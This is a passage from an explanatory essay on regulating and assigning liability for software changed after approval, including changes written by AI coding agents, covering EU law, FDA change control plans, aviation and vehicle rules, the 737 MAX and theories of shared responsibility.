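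Riegler and colleagues also doubt that the Act's other provisions cover the harness builder. Its rule on substantial modification applies only to changes to an existing high-risk system, and an openly available model may not be one. The duties for general-purpose models fall on the company that developed the model. A company that uses a harness only internally may never trigger the duties that begin when a system goes on the market or into service.

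The last of these points is weaker than the others, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system for its intended purpose. There is also no gap if the company sells its product for a listed purpose. In another of CERRE's examples, a company connects a general-purpose chat system to a recruiting tool that ranks CVs. The company does no training, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chat system's purpose. Similarly, adding tools to a system that is already high-risk could be a substantial modification.

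The gap therefore mostly concerns dangerous abilities that don't belong to any listed purpose. Riegler and colleagues are concerned about systems that can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software, and they describe the law's coverage of harness builders as "contested", not absent. They want a duty to assess such a system to fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do, but they leave regulators to decide who should pay for harm.

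### When the high-risk rules start

The high-risk rules, including Article 25, don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Its vendor would have an unfortunate incentive to avoid significant changes or describe them as minor, although the law is meant to ensure that someone checks such changes.

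The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification. *Article 96*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets no deadline for them, though it sets one of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product law. CERRE reports that the guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June 2026. The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk existed only as a draft in mid-November. Until the Commission publishes final guidance, a company deciding whether a new model needs a new assessment has to rely on the definition and on comparisons with other product laws.

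### Compensation for harm

Suppose the supplier puts its alarm software on the EU market in January 2027. In June its agent writes the thirty-second rule, and in July a patient on the opioid ward suffers brain damage after a series of dips that triggered no alert. The new product liability directive covers this software because it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The previous rules still apply to most older products.

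Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, even when the supplier delivers it as an online service. Because liability is strict, the patient doesn't have to show that anybody was careless, only that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her. Liability doesn't depend on whether an engineer read the agent's change.

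Nor can the supplier plead ignorance, the excuse that Reed and colleagues feared light monitoring would provide.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The supplier could have used this defence for the June update. The directive removes it if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A supplier would therefore lose the defence whether it shipped the faulty rule or knew about the missed dips and did nothing.

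The directive requires courts to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or gain new features after release when they decide whether a product is defective. A supplier therefore can't blame someone else for what its model learned in use.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. If the hospital had paid a contractor to rewrite the alarm rule without the supplier's agreement, the patient would probably have a claim against the hospital or the contractor. Whoever modified the product can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part they didn't change. A change is substantial if it meets the test in the relevant product safety law. Where no such test exists, a change is substantial if it altered the product's performance, purpose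 or type in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen, and made the product riskier.

The patient will need evidence that only the supplier has. Courts can order the supplier to disclose it, and can presume the software was defective if the supplier doesn't. They can also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The supplier may rebut either presumption. If the supplier never kept the agent's logs, national courts will have to decide whether that counts as a failure to disclose. If it doesn't, suppliers will have a good reason to keep fewer records.

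Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of personal data. The hospital couldn't use it to recover the cost of replacing the alarm software, and an airline couldn't use it to recover a loss like Delta's. A job applicant rejected by a faulty recruitment tool would usually have no claim either, because lost salary is a purely financial loss. Businesses can still sue under their contracts or national law. Claims generally expire three years after the person learns of the harm, and no later than ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

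British patients don't have these rights yet. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed bringing software and AI systems under the UK's existing strict liability rules. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to report late that year. The government will then decide whether to legislate. In the meantime, a British supplier that sells in the EU may have to meet the EU's rules.

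### Security updates

A third EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers many programs that are not AI systems. It requires manufacturers to assess a product's security risks, fix weaknesses throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years, and provide free security updates. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a weakness must warn the authorities within 24 hours. As adopted, the Act applied this reporting duty from September 2026 and most of the others from December 2027. It excludes medical devices, which have their own rules.

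Its definition of a substantial modification has the same structure as the AI Act's. Under draft guidance that CERRE describes, the question is whether an update brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment didn't anticipate, such as a new way for attackers to get in. If a coding agent fixes a weakness in an accounting program by changing one line, that is routine maintenance. If the agent also adds a connection to an outside service to monitor the program, it may have given attackers a new route, which a reviewer who checked only whether the weakness was gone would miss. The manufacturer would then need to examine whether the update was still routine.

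The European Commission has since published practical guidance, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Developers outside Europe will also find it useful, because anyone who sells covered software in the EU has to comply with the Act.

### Checking before release or paying after harm

A duty to check a changed system takes effect before anyone gets hurt, and it can protect people who would never know they had a claim. A job applicant rarely finds out that a retrained tool ranked her lower, and a patient's family may not know that the old rule would have triggered an alarm. But the duty applies only if the change meets the law's definitions, and the company that would pay for a new assessment often decides whether it does.

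Liability doesn't depend on anyone classifying the change correctly. If a one-line edit causes an injury, the supplier can be liable even if lawyers would have classified the edit as maintenance. Liability also lets the supplier decide how much testing each change needs, which is sensible because the supplier knows more about its code than a regulator does.

The weakness of relying on liability is that many people who are harmed never claim. Suppose a change has a 1% chance of causing €2 million of harm, and a €5,000 test would catch the fault. The expected harm is €20,000, so the test is well worth running. But if only one injured person in ten succeeds in court, the supplier expects to pay €2,000 and saves money by skipping the test. The test would pay for itself for the supplier only if at least one in four succeeded. Insurance could weaken the incentive further unless the insurer asks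 about testing.

For the recruitment tool, the two laws provide little more than a duty to check, because the directive rarely compensates people for losing a job. For the alarm rule, the directive would let an injured patient claim, but the AI Act probably doesn't apply to a simple threshold, so any duty to test the rule before nurses rely on it would have to come from medical device law. If the supplier breached that duty, the patient could ask the court to presume that the software was defective, so requiring a check before release can also help someone who is harmed later.

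## How do medicine, aviation and road transport handle software that changes after approval?

In most countries, a regulator must approve a medical device, an airliner or a car before a company can sell it. When the software later changes, the manufacturer does most of the testing in all three industries, but the regulators approve different things. The FDA can approve a list of future changes. Aviation authorities approve the changed design, often through the manufacturer's own staff. Vehicle authorities approve the manufacturer's process for making updates, and review the vehicle again if an update affects something they had approved.

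### Approving a change before anyone makes it

An American medical device maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the median application for a machine learning-enabled device took 162 days in 2024. In that time, a supplier that releases a new version every two weeks would release eleven more.

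Since December 2022 the law has offered an alternative. The manufacturer can submit a change control plan with its application, and if FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer may later make the planned changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025, explains what the plan should contain:

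1. The description of modifications lists the permitted changes. FDA recommends keeping the list short and each change specific enough to test.
2. The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change might affect another, and what all of them would do together.

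The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and altering the plan itself generally requires another application.

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, which is similar to the hospital alarm, an AI model monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects instability about as well as the original did. A retrained model that meets both conditions can go straight into use. In a second version, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. That requires a new application, even though the device has improved, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

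### A plan for the hospital alarm

FDA wrote this guidance for devices that contain an AI model, which the alarm's simple threshold rule doesn't, but the law allows plans for other devices too. The supplier's plan might look like this. (The limits are invented.)

| Part of the plan | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted changes | The supplier may improve how the software recognises a slipped sensor, and may lengthen the delay before an alert from 10 seconds to at most 15. The 90% oxygen threshold stays as it is. |
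| Test protocol | The supplier replays the original rule, the current rule and the new rule on recordings that its coding agent has never seen. False alarms must fall by at least 20%. Of 400 dangerous dips from opioid wards that the original rule caught, the new rule may miss no more than three. The agent gets two attempts per set of recordings. |
| Impact assessment | The two changes could add up. If the sensor check discards six seconds of doubtful signal and the delay is 15 seconds, a patient may wait 21 seconds for an alert. The supplier must therefore test the changes together. |

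Suppose the agent writes a better sensor check and lengthens the delay to 12 seconds. False alarms fall by 28%, and the new rule misses one of the 400 dips. This change fits the plan, so the supplier records the results, updates the instructions for use, tells the hospitals and releases the update.

The 30-second rule exceeds the 15-second limit, so the supplier would have to apply to FDA even if the rule had passed every test. A 14-second delay that missed nine of the 400 dips would be a permitted kind of change, but it would fail the protocol, so the supplier would have to record the failure and keep the old rule.

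The limit is three misses because a rule that really missed 2% of such dips would have only about a 4% chance of missing three or fewer out of 400. But an agent could easily write twenty rules that bad, and if the results are independent, the chance that at least one would pass is about 56% (1 − 0.96²⁰), which is why only two attempts are allowed.

The supplier replays the original rule as well as the current one, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed over many updates even if each update passes. The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare a modified device with both the original version and the version just before it.

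The choice of recordings matters too. If the 400 dips had come from all wards, with only 20 from patients on opioids, a rule could miss three of those 20 and still pass. The FDA asks manufacturers to show that their test data represent the patients who will use the device, which should help prevent this.

### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found predetermined change control plans for 43 of the devices (5.4%), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

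Other counts are higher. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, counted 30 among 295 clearances in 2025. Together that makes 58, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the researchers must have counted differently. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) lists plans for 12 of 86 devices in the second quarter of 2026. On any of these counts, at least five out of six devices have no plan.

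The counts also don't show how many changes manufacturers have made under their plans. One published example is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. Its developers retrained it under an authorised plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity on data from patients not included in the retraining, and do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. Most software companies could copy these sensible conditions without waiting for a regulator.

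Hospitals may not notice when a manufacturer changes software under its plan. Among plans whose public records described how users would hear about changes, Eglovitch reports that 70% relied on the label or instructions for use, only 33% on a notice in the software, and 30% on direct correspondence (some used several methods). FDA suggests, but doesn't require, that manufacturers consider whether users can opt out of an update.

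The plans do not yet cover much self-modification either. FDA is willing to consider plans that let software update itself, and suggests firm limits on what it can change. But an FDA official said in late 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI devices, Healthcare Dive reported, and *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, describes devices on the market as generally "locked". It is unclear how far a manufacturer may rely on one AI model to judge changes to another. FDA's guidance sets no pass marks for AI judges, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that such a judge selects.

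### Who watches a medical device, and who answers for it?

The manufacturer is responsible for monitoring the device after each change. FDA receives reports when a device may have harmed someone. But *AEGIS* points out that a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event, so an alarm that misses slightly more dips every month might never appear in FDA's database. The manufacturer's plan also covers only its own device, so a hospital with linked systems, like the one in CERRE's example, still needs local validation.

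Approval of the first version doesn't guarantee a good baseline. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which were associated with 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan takes a serious legal risk. FDA considers that such a departure would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and can ask a court to seize it or stop its sale. Injured patients may be able to sue as well, though this depends on how the device got its approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that approval through FDA's strictest route blocks many claims under state law. None of the 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues studied took that route, and patients can usually still sue over devices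 that FDA cleared by the ordinary one. (The EU's AI Act also exempts foreseen changes from a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that it doesn't specify how much detail the manufacturer's plan needs.)

### Aviation: more harm, more independent checking

Aircraft makers follow DO-178C, a software standard that regulators in the US and Europe accept as a way of showing that software is safe. The manufacturer first works out what could happen if the software failed. The answer determines how many objectives the software team must meet and how many of them must be checked independently.

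| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

At Levels A and B, for example, someone other than the author must check that the code meets the detailed requirements. At Level C the check is still required, but the author may do it. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B's but twelve more requirements for independence, so for the most dangerous software the standard mainly changes who does the checking.

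Independence here means that a different person does the check, though that person may work for the same company. This is a much weaker requirement than an independent audit, but under it He's company could not have let some changes through without a human reviewer unless it had shown that its AI reviewer was reliable. DO-178C allows a tool to replace a human checker. If a team uses a tool to skip or automate a check and doesn't verify the output, it must first qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that the tool does that job properly. A language model that gives different verdicts on the same code would be hard to qualify.

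When aircraft software changes, the team identifies the parts the change could affect and checks them again. In the US, the manufacturer also classifies the design change as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's reliability, operation or other characteristics that matter to safety, and the manufacturer can usually approve it through an agreed procedure. A major change needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or someone acting for it. After approval, the manufacturer must report certain failures, and the FAA can order every airline to make a repair.

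Aviation regulators have so far avoided systems that learn in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, from March 2024, covers models that finish learning before approval. The FAA's AI roadmap of July 2024 separates AI that has already learned from AI that continues to learn in operation. A manufacturer that retrains a model on the ground can test the result as a new version of the software, but if a model retrained itself during a flight, the aircraft would be running a version that nobody had tested.

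### The Boeing 737 MAX

The amount of checking under this system depends on how dangerous the manufacturer thinks a failure would be. Boeing underestimated that danger on the 737 MAX. The plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. A faulty sensor reading set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

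Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, still during development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided what training pilots would need told the inspector general that they didn't. Here too, people relied on an assessment of an earlier version.

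The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing. American law lets a manufacturer's employees act as the FAA's representatives, examining evidence and approving parts of the design. This has advantages, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft far better than a government official could, and the FAA could never have hired enough people to do all the work itself. But Boeing paid these employees and made decisions about their careers.

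An investigation by the House of Representatives' transport committee, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result but didn't report it to the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

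Experts from ten aviation authorities had reached a similar view in October 2019, finding that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. This seems the most important finding for anyone who delegates checking. The FAA had to understand the system to decide sensibly which work to hand over, and it depended on Boeing for that understanding.

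A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Department, however, concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and should continue. FAA engineers with the full facts might have made the same assumption about how pilots would react, but they would have had less reason to keep quiet about a result that contradicted it.

Monitoring also failed, even though it correctly identified the danger. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash happened about three months after that estimate. Regulators then grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not let US airlines fly it again for 20 months.

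Boeing was held accountable mostly through payments. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. About $1.8 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families, and $244 million to the government as a penalty. Boeing later accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight. Prosecutors revived the charge in 2024, but a judge dismissed it in November 2025 at the government's request, after Boeing had agreed to further payments. A jury acquitted the only employee charged.

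In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but changed its rules. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and must review new or unusual safety-critical features before delegating work on them. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input. Employees acting for the FAA also have a way to report problems, and it is illegal for a supervisor to interfere with them.

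### Cars: approving the update process

Carmakers send out updates far more often than aircraft makers do. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, handles frequent updates mainly by regulating the carmaker's process. A carmaker must have a software update management system, meaning documented procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. A national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Without this certificate, the carmaker can't get approval for a new type of vehicle under the regulation.

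For each update, the carmaker must:

- identify which vehicles should get it, and confirm that it is compatible with their current hardware and software
- work out which other systems in the vehicle depend on the part that is changing
- decide whether it affects anything that the authority approved, such as the brakes or steering
- keep a record of the change and of the evidence that it is safe
- tell the owner what the update is for and what it will change.

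If an update makes an approved system's approval documents out of date, the carmaker has to go back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must return to its previous software version or go into a safe state. The vehicle can carry an identification number for the software behind each approved system, so an inspector can tell whether the car has the approved version. Operators of ordinary business software would benefit from a similar number, particularly if it also identified the AI model used.

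The authority relies heavily on the carmaker's own judgement of whether an update affects an approved system, which is a familiar weakness of process audits. If a coding agent edited the entertainment system and slowed a warning light that ran on the same processor, the carmaker would go back to the authority only if its analysis had identified the connection.

The regulation has applied to every new vehicle in the EU since July 2024. Before that, it covered only new types of vehicle. Japan and other countries that use the UN's system of vehicle approvals also apply it. The US does not, and American carmakers certify their own vehicles, though the government can require a recall if it finds a safety defect.

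Carmakers in the United States can update a car's software without outside approval, as an incident at Tesla shows. In October 2021 Tesla sent a new version of its driver assistance software to cars whose owners were testing it. Some of the cars gave false collision warnings or braked unexpectedly. Tesla began reverting them to the previous version within hours and later filed a recall covering 11,704 vehicles. Not needing approval also let Tesla reverse the update quickly, but for a few hours the faulty software had put the drivers behind those cars at risk as well.

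### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers self-driving vehicles, which may have no driver to blame. It separates responsibility for how a vehicle drives from responsibility for overseeing its journeys.

The authorised self-driving entity is usually the company that built the vehicle or its driving software. Before the government authorises a vehicle, this company must show that the vehicle can drive safely and legally, and that the company itself is reputable, competent and financially sound. The company remains responsible after the vehicle goes on the road. A person in the vehicle who could take over generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives itself, but is still responsible for matters such as insurance.

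If a vehicle travels with no one responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. The same company may be both the operator and the authorised entity. Suppose an update makes driverless taxis stop in the road whenever they detect a siren, blocking ambulances. The authorised entity would have to explain why it released the update, and the operator how long the first taxi stood there before anyone noticed and why it kept sending out taxis after that one stopped.

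The government can fine either company and can suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation or the operator's licence. Either company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or leaves out information that matters, and some managers can be personally liable. The government must also monitor how well authorised vehicles perform and report on it every year. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn what went wrong, not to assign blame, which ought to make engineers more willing to talk to them.

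Compensation follows an earlier law, from 2018. If an insured vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first, so the victim doesn't need to work out whose software failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can refuse to cover an owner's own losses if the owner altered the software when the policy prohibited it, or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

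Most of this regime isn't operating yet. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026 and introduce the full regime in the second half of 2027. Regulations must still settle much of the detail, including what a company has to do before it changes an authorised vehicle's software. Those requirements will be important because a self-driving system may change many times between its authorisation and its first serious accident.

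UN Regulation 157 already covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane, and since 2023 it has allowed them to drive at up to 130 km/h and change lanes. Negotiators have drafted broader rules for automated vehicles that would require manufacturers to pass an audit of their safety management, present a structured argument that their systems are safe, and report on how the systems perform in use. They scheduled the vote for June 2026. A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after its adoption, so manufacturers could not have used this one for approvals in 2026 even if it passed.

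### What other software could borrow

| | Medical devices (US) | Aircraft (US) | Cars (UN Regulation 156) | Self-driving vehicles (Britain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests a change? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, with separate checkers for the riskiest software | The manufacturer | The authorised self-driving entity |
| Who approves it? | FDA, or the manufacturer within an approved plan | The FAA, or Boeing-style delegates acting for it; the manufacturer for minor changes | The authority if the change affects its approval; otherwise the manufacturer | The government authorises the vehicle; regulations on later changes are still to come |
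| Who monitors it? | The manufacturer; FDA collects reports of harm | The manufacturer and airlines; the FAA can order repairs | The manufacturer and the authority | Both companies, the government and its inspectors |
| Who answers for failure? | The manufacturer | Mostly the manufacturer; airlines for their own operation | The manufacturer | The entity for the driving, the operator for its oversight; the insurer pays victims first |

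In all three fields, somebody outside the company can find out which version was approved and stop the company from selling or using a different one. The manufacturer also stays responsible after release, and the authority can make it repair or withdraw a product even if that product passed every test. The regulator needs to know enough to ask for the right evidence, but it doesn't need to read the code. The FAA failed to ask for the right evidence about MCAS.

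Some of these approaches depend on software changing slowly. At He's company, an engineer was proposing about 44 changes a month by April 2026. In the 162 days of a median FDA review, that engineer would propose about 236 more. No regulator could review them one at a time, so fast-changing software needs either a plan with limits or an approved process. A plan is better where a company can measure the harm it wants to prevent. An approved process covers changes nobody foresaw, but it is much easier to satisfy without making the product safe.

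Plans like the FDA's also depend on the product having a narrow purpose. The alarm's supplier can count missed dips because everyone agrees that the alarm exists to catch them. A general-purpose office agent might both summarise contracts and reject job applicants, and a pass mark on one task would be little evidence of how well it does the other. Its supplier could still write a plan for particular uses, such as recruitment, and block uses it hasn't tested. That restriction would be sensible, but it would remove some of the versatility that the supplier is selling.

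The regulator's power to withhold permission is the hardest thing to copy. The FDA can keep a device off the market and the FAA can ground an aircraft, but a supplier of accounting software needs no one's permission to release an update. A large customer could write FDA-style limits into its contract and refuse any version outside them. A small customer might get the same protection if its insurer or trade association negotiated the terms. If no one can refuse a release, even a company with an excellent change control plan can rewrite it when a change fails.

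## Can the checking be shared without leaving nobody accountable?

When several organisations check the same change, one may catch what another missed, but each may also rely on the others to do the checking. The supplier may skip testing the update on the opioid ward because it expects the hospital to try it there, and the hospital may install the update because the supplier has tested it. If a patient then comes to harm, each can blame the other with some justification.

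### Many hands and other excuses

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem in software in 1996, using the political theorist Dennis Thompson's phrase "many hands". She listed three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim to own software while refusing liability for it.

One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between 1985 and 1987. Some of its software came from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, which had hardware locks that blocked overdoses. The new machine relied on software for that protection, so a fault that had done little harm in the old machine could now kill. None of the people involved could have caused the accidents alone. A programmer had written the fault, engineers had removed the locks, managers had reused the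 code, and hospital staff had grown used to carrying on after frequent error messages.

A coding agent makes it easier to blame the computer. The supplier can say that its agent wrote the thirty-second rule, but that doesn't explain why the supplier released it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a view of responsibility that suits shared work better than looking for someone to blame. On this view, people have duties because of their roles, and the aim is to identify and fulfil those duties, which an organisation can do before anything goes wrong.

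### Can anyone answer for a machine that learns?

Andreas Matthias, who worked as a programmer before turning to philosophy, thought that learning machines created a deeper problem than many hands. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
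2. A machine's manual tells the operator what the machine will do. That gives the operator control, and responsibility with it. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

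In one of Matthias's examples, a lift learns traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented that particular wait. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

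The main reply is that whoever chose to release a machine with unpredictable behaviour can answer for that choice. The lift maker couldn't foresee this particular wait, but it could foresee that a lift learning by trial and error would sometimes leave people stranded. It could have added a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, saying that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, though there may have been no safe alternative to sell. The lack of an alternative would excuse some errors, but not the failure to add such a simple rule.

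The reply doesn't remove the gap completely. A company may set sensible limits, test well and give clear warnings, and its machine may still hurt someone in a way nobody could have foreseen. It would be unfair to blame anyone for that. But only blame is missing, because the company can still explain what it did and the victim can still be compensated through strict liability or insurance.

The gap is also narrower for edited code than for a retrained model. Matthias sees no great problem with programs whose rules people can inspect and correct, and the thirty-second rule is a line of code that any engineer could read. He does worry about programs that write programs, because machine-made code comes between programmers and their product. Coding agents, though, usually cause trouble by producing too much code to read. A company with this problem has chosen to produce changes faster than it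 can review them, so it has more control than the lift maker had.

In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. That is more a problem of the companies' power than of predicting what software will do, and it seems closer to the difficulty a small hospital has with its software supplier.

### Blame lands on the nearest person

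When responsibility is unclear, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Here, though, the person takes the blame for technology they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. Yet within two weeks a newspaper blamed "human error" in a headline, and the presidential commission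 later wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", even though it also found systemic problems.

On the opioid ward, the person nearest the accident would be the nurse, who got no alert from the software. At the supplier, it would be the engineer who approved the rule, perhaps as one of thirteen changes that day. Either may have made a real mistake, as the operators did at Three Mile Island, but if the hospital investigates only the nurse, the rule will stay in place.

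According to an article on AIhub, people in this position also do the corrective work that prevents most failures, and others then credit the AI with the result. If nurses who distrust the new alarm check their patients by hand every ten minutes, the supplier may see months without an incident and conclude that the rule is safe. The hospital should therefore record the nurses' extra checks as evidence about the alarm.

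### Giving the duty to whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

Economists and legal scholars ask which arrangement prevents the most harm for the money. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

Suppose 400 hospitals use the alarm. The supplier can test an update for missed dips for $30,000. A similar test would cost each hospital $5,000, or $2 million in total, so the supplier should do it. But testing how the alarm works with each hospital's other systems might cost the supplier $20,000 per hospital, because it would have to recreate every setup. A hospital could run that test on its own equipment for $5,000, so the hospitals should do it. Calabresi's rule can therefore divide the checking of a single update between the supplier and the hospitals, according to the kind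 of fault.

The party that can check the software most cheaply often needs help from others. For example, the supplier can test how the software handles short dips for $30,000, but only if a hospital sends it recordings from an opioid ward.

The rule also fails if the party that could prevent the harm can't pay for the damage. Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof" problem in 1986. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and the supplier's $30,000 test would catch it. The expected harm is $100,000, so the test is worth running. But a supplier with only $2 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $20,000 and it saves money by skipping the test. It would have to own at least $3 million before the threat of a lawsuit made the test worthwhile.

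A law could require the supplier to carry $10 million of insurance, which would help if the insurer asked about testing. Alternatively, it could require the test directly or make a richer company share the liability. A model provider could afford to pay, but it has never seen the alarm, so it could do little to prevent the harm.

Sharing the liability can weaken each party's reason to check. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that when a team divides a joint result among its members, and outsiders can see only that result, no division gives every member enough reason to make the right effort. Suppose the supplier, the hospital and the laboratory agree to split any loss equally. Each can run a check that costs $40,000 and lowers the expected loss by $90,000. Each keeps only a third of that benefit, $30,000, so each skips its check. Together they save $120,000 but add $270,000 to the expected loss,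 which leaves each $50,000 worse off than if all three had checked.

Holmström proposed bringing in an outsider so that the members' shares no longer have to add up to exactly what the team gains or loses. If each organisation had to pay the whole loss, with the surplus going to a public fund, each would save $90,000 by spending $40,000. But three full penalties for one accident would seem harsh, and they would make Shavell's problem worse by increasing the chance that someone can't pay.

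Making each organisation's effort visible is usually better. If a regulator can tell whether the hospital ran its own check, it can penalise the hospital for skipping it, and the hospital can no longer rely on the others to absorb most of the cost. In many legal systems, an injured patient can recover full damages from any one of the responsible parties without waiting for them to settle their shares.

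### Two checks that miss the same faults

Suppose 1,000 harmful changes reach the developer's tests, which miss 20% of them. The operator then checks the remaining 200.

| | The operator writes its own tests | The operator reuses the developer's tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful changes that reach the operator | 200 | 200 |
| Share of those that the operator misses | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful changes that get through both checks | 100 | 180 |
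| Share of all 1,000 that the operator's check would catch on its own | 50% | 82% |

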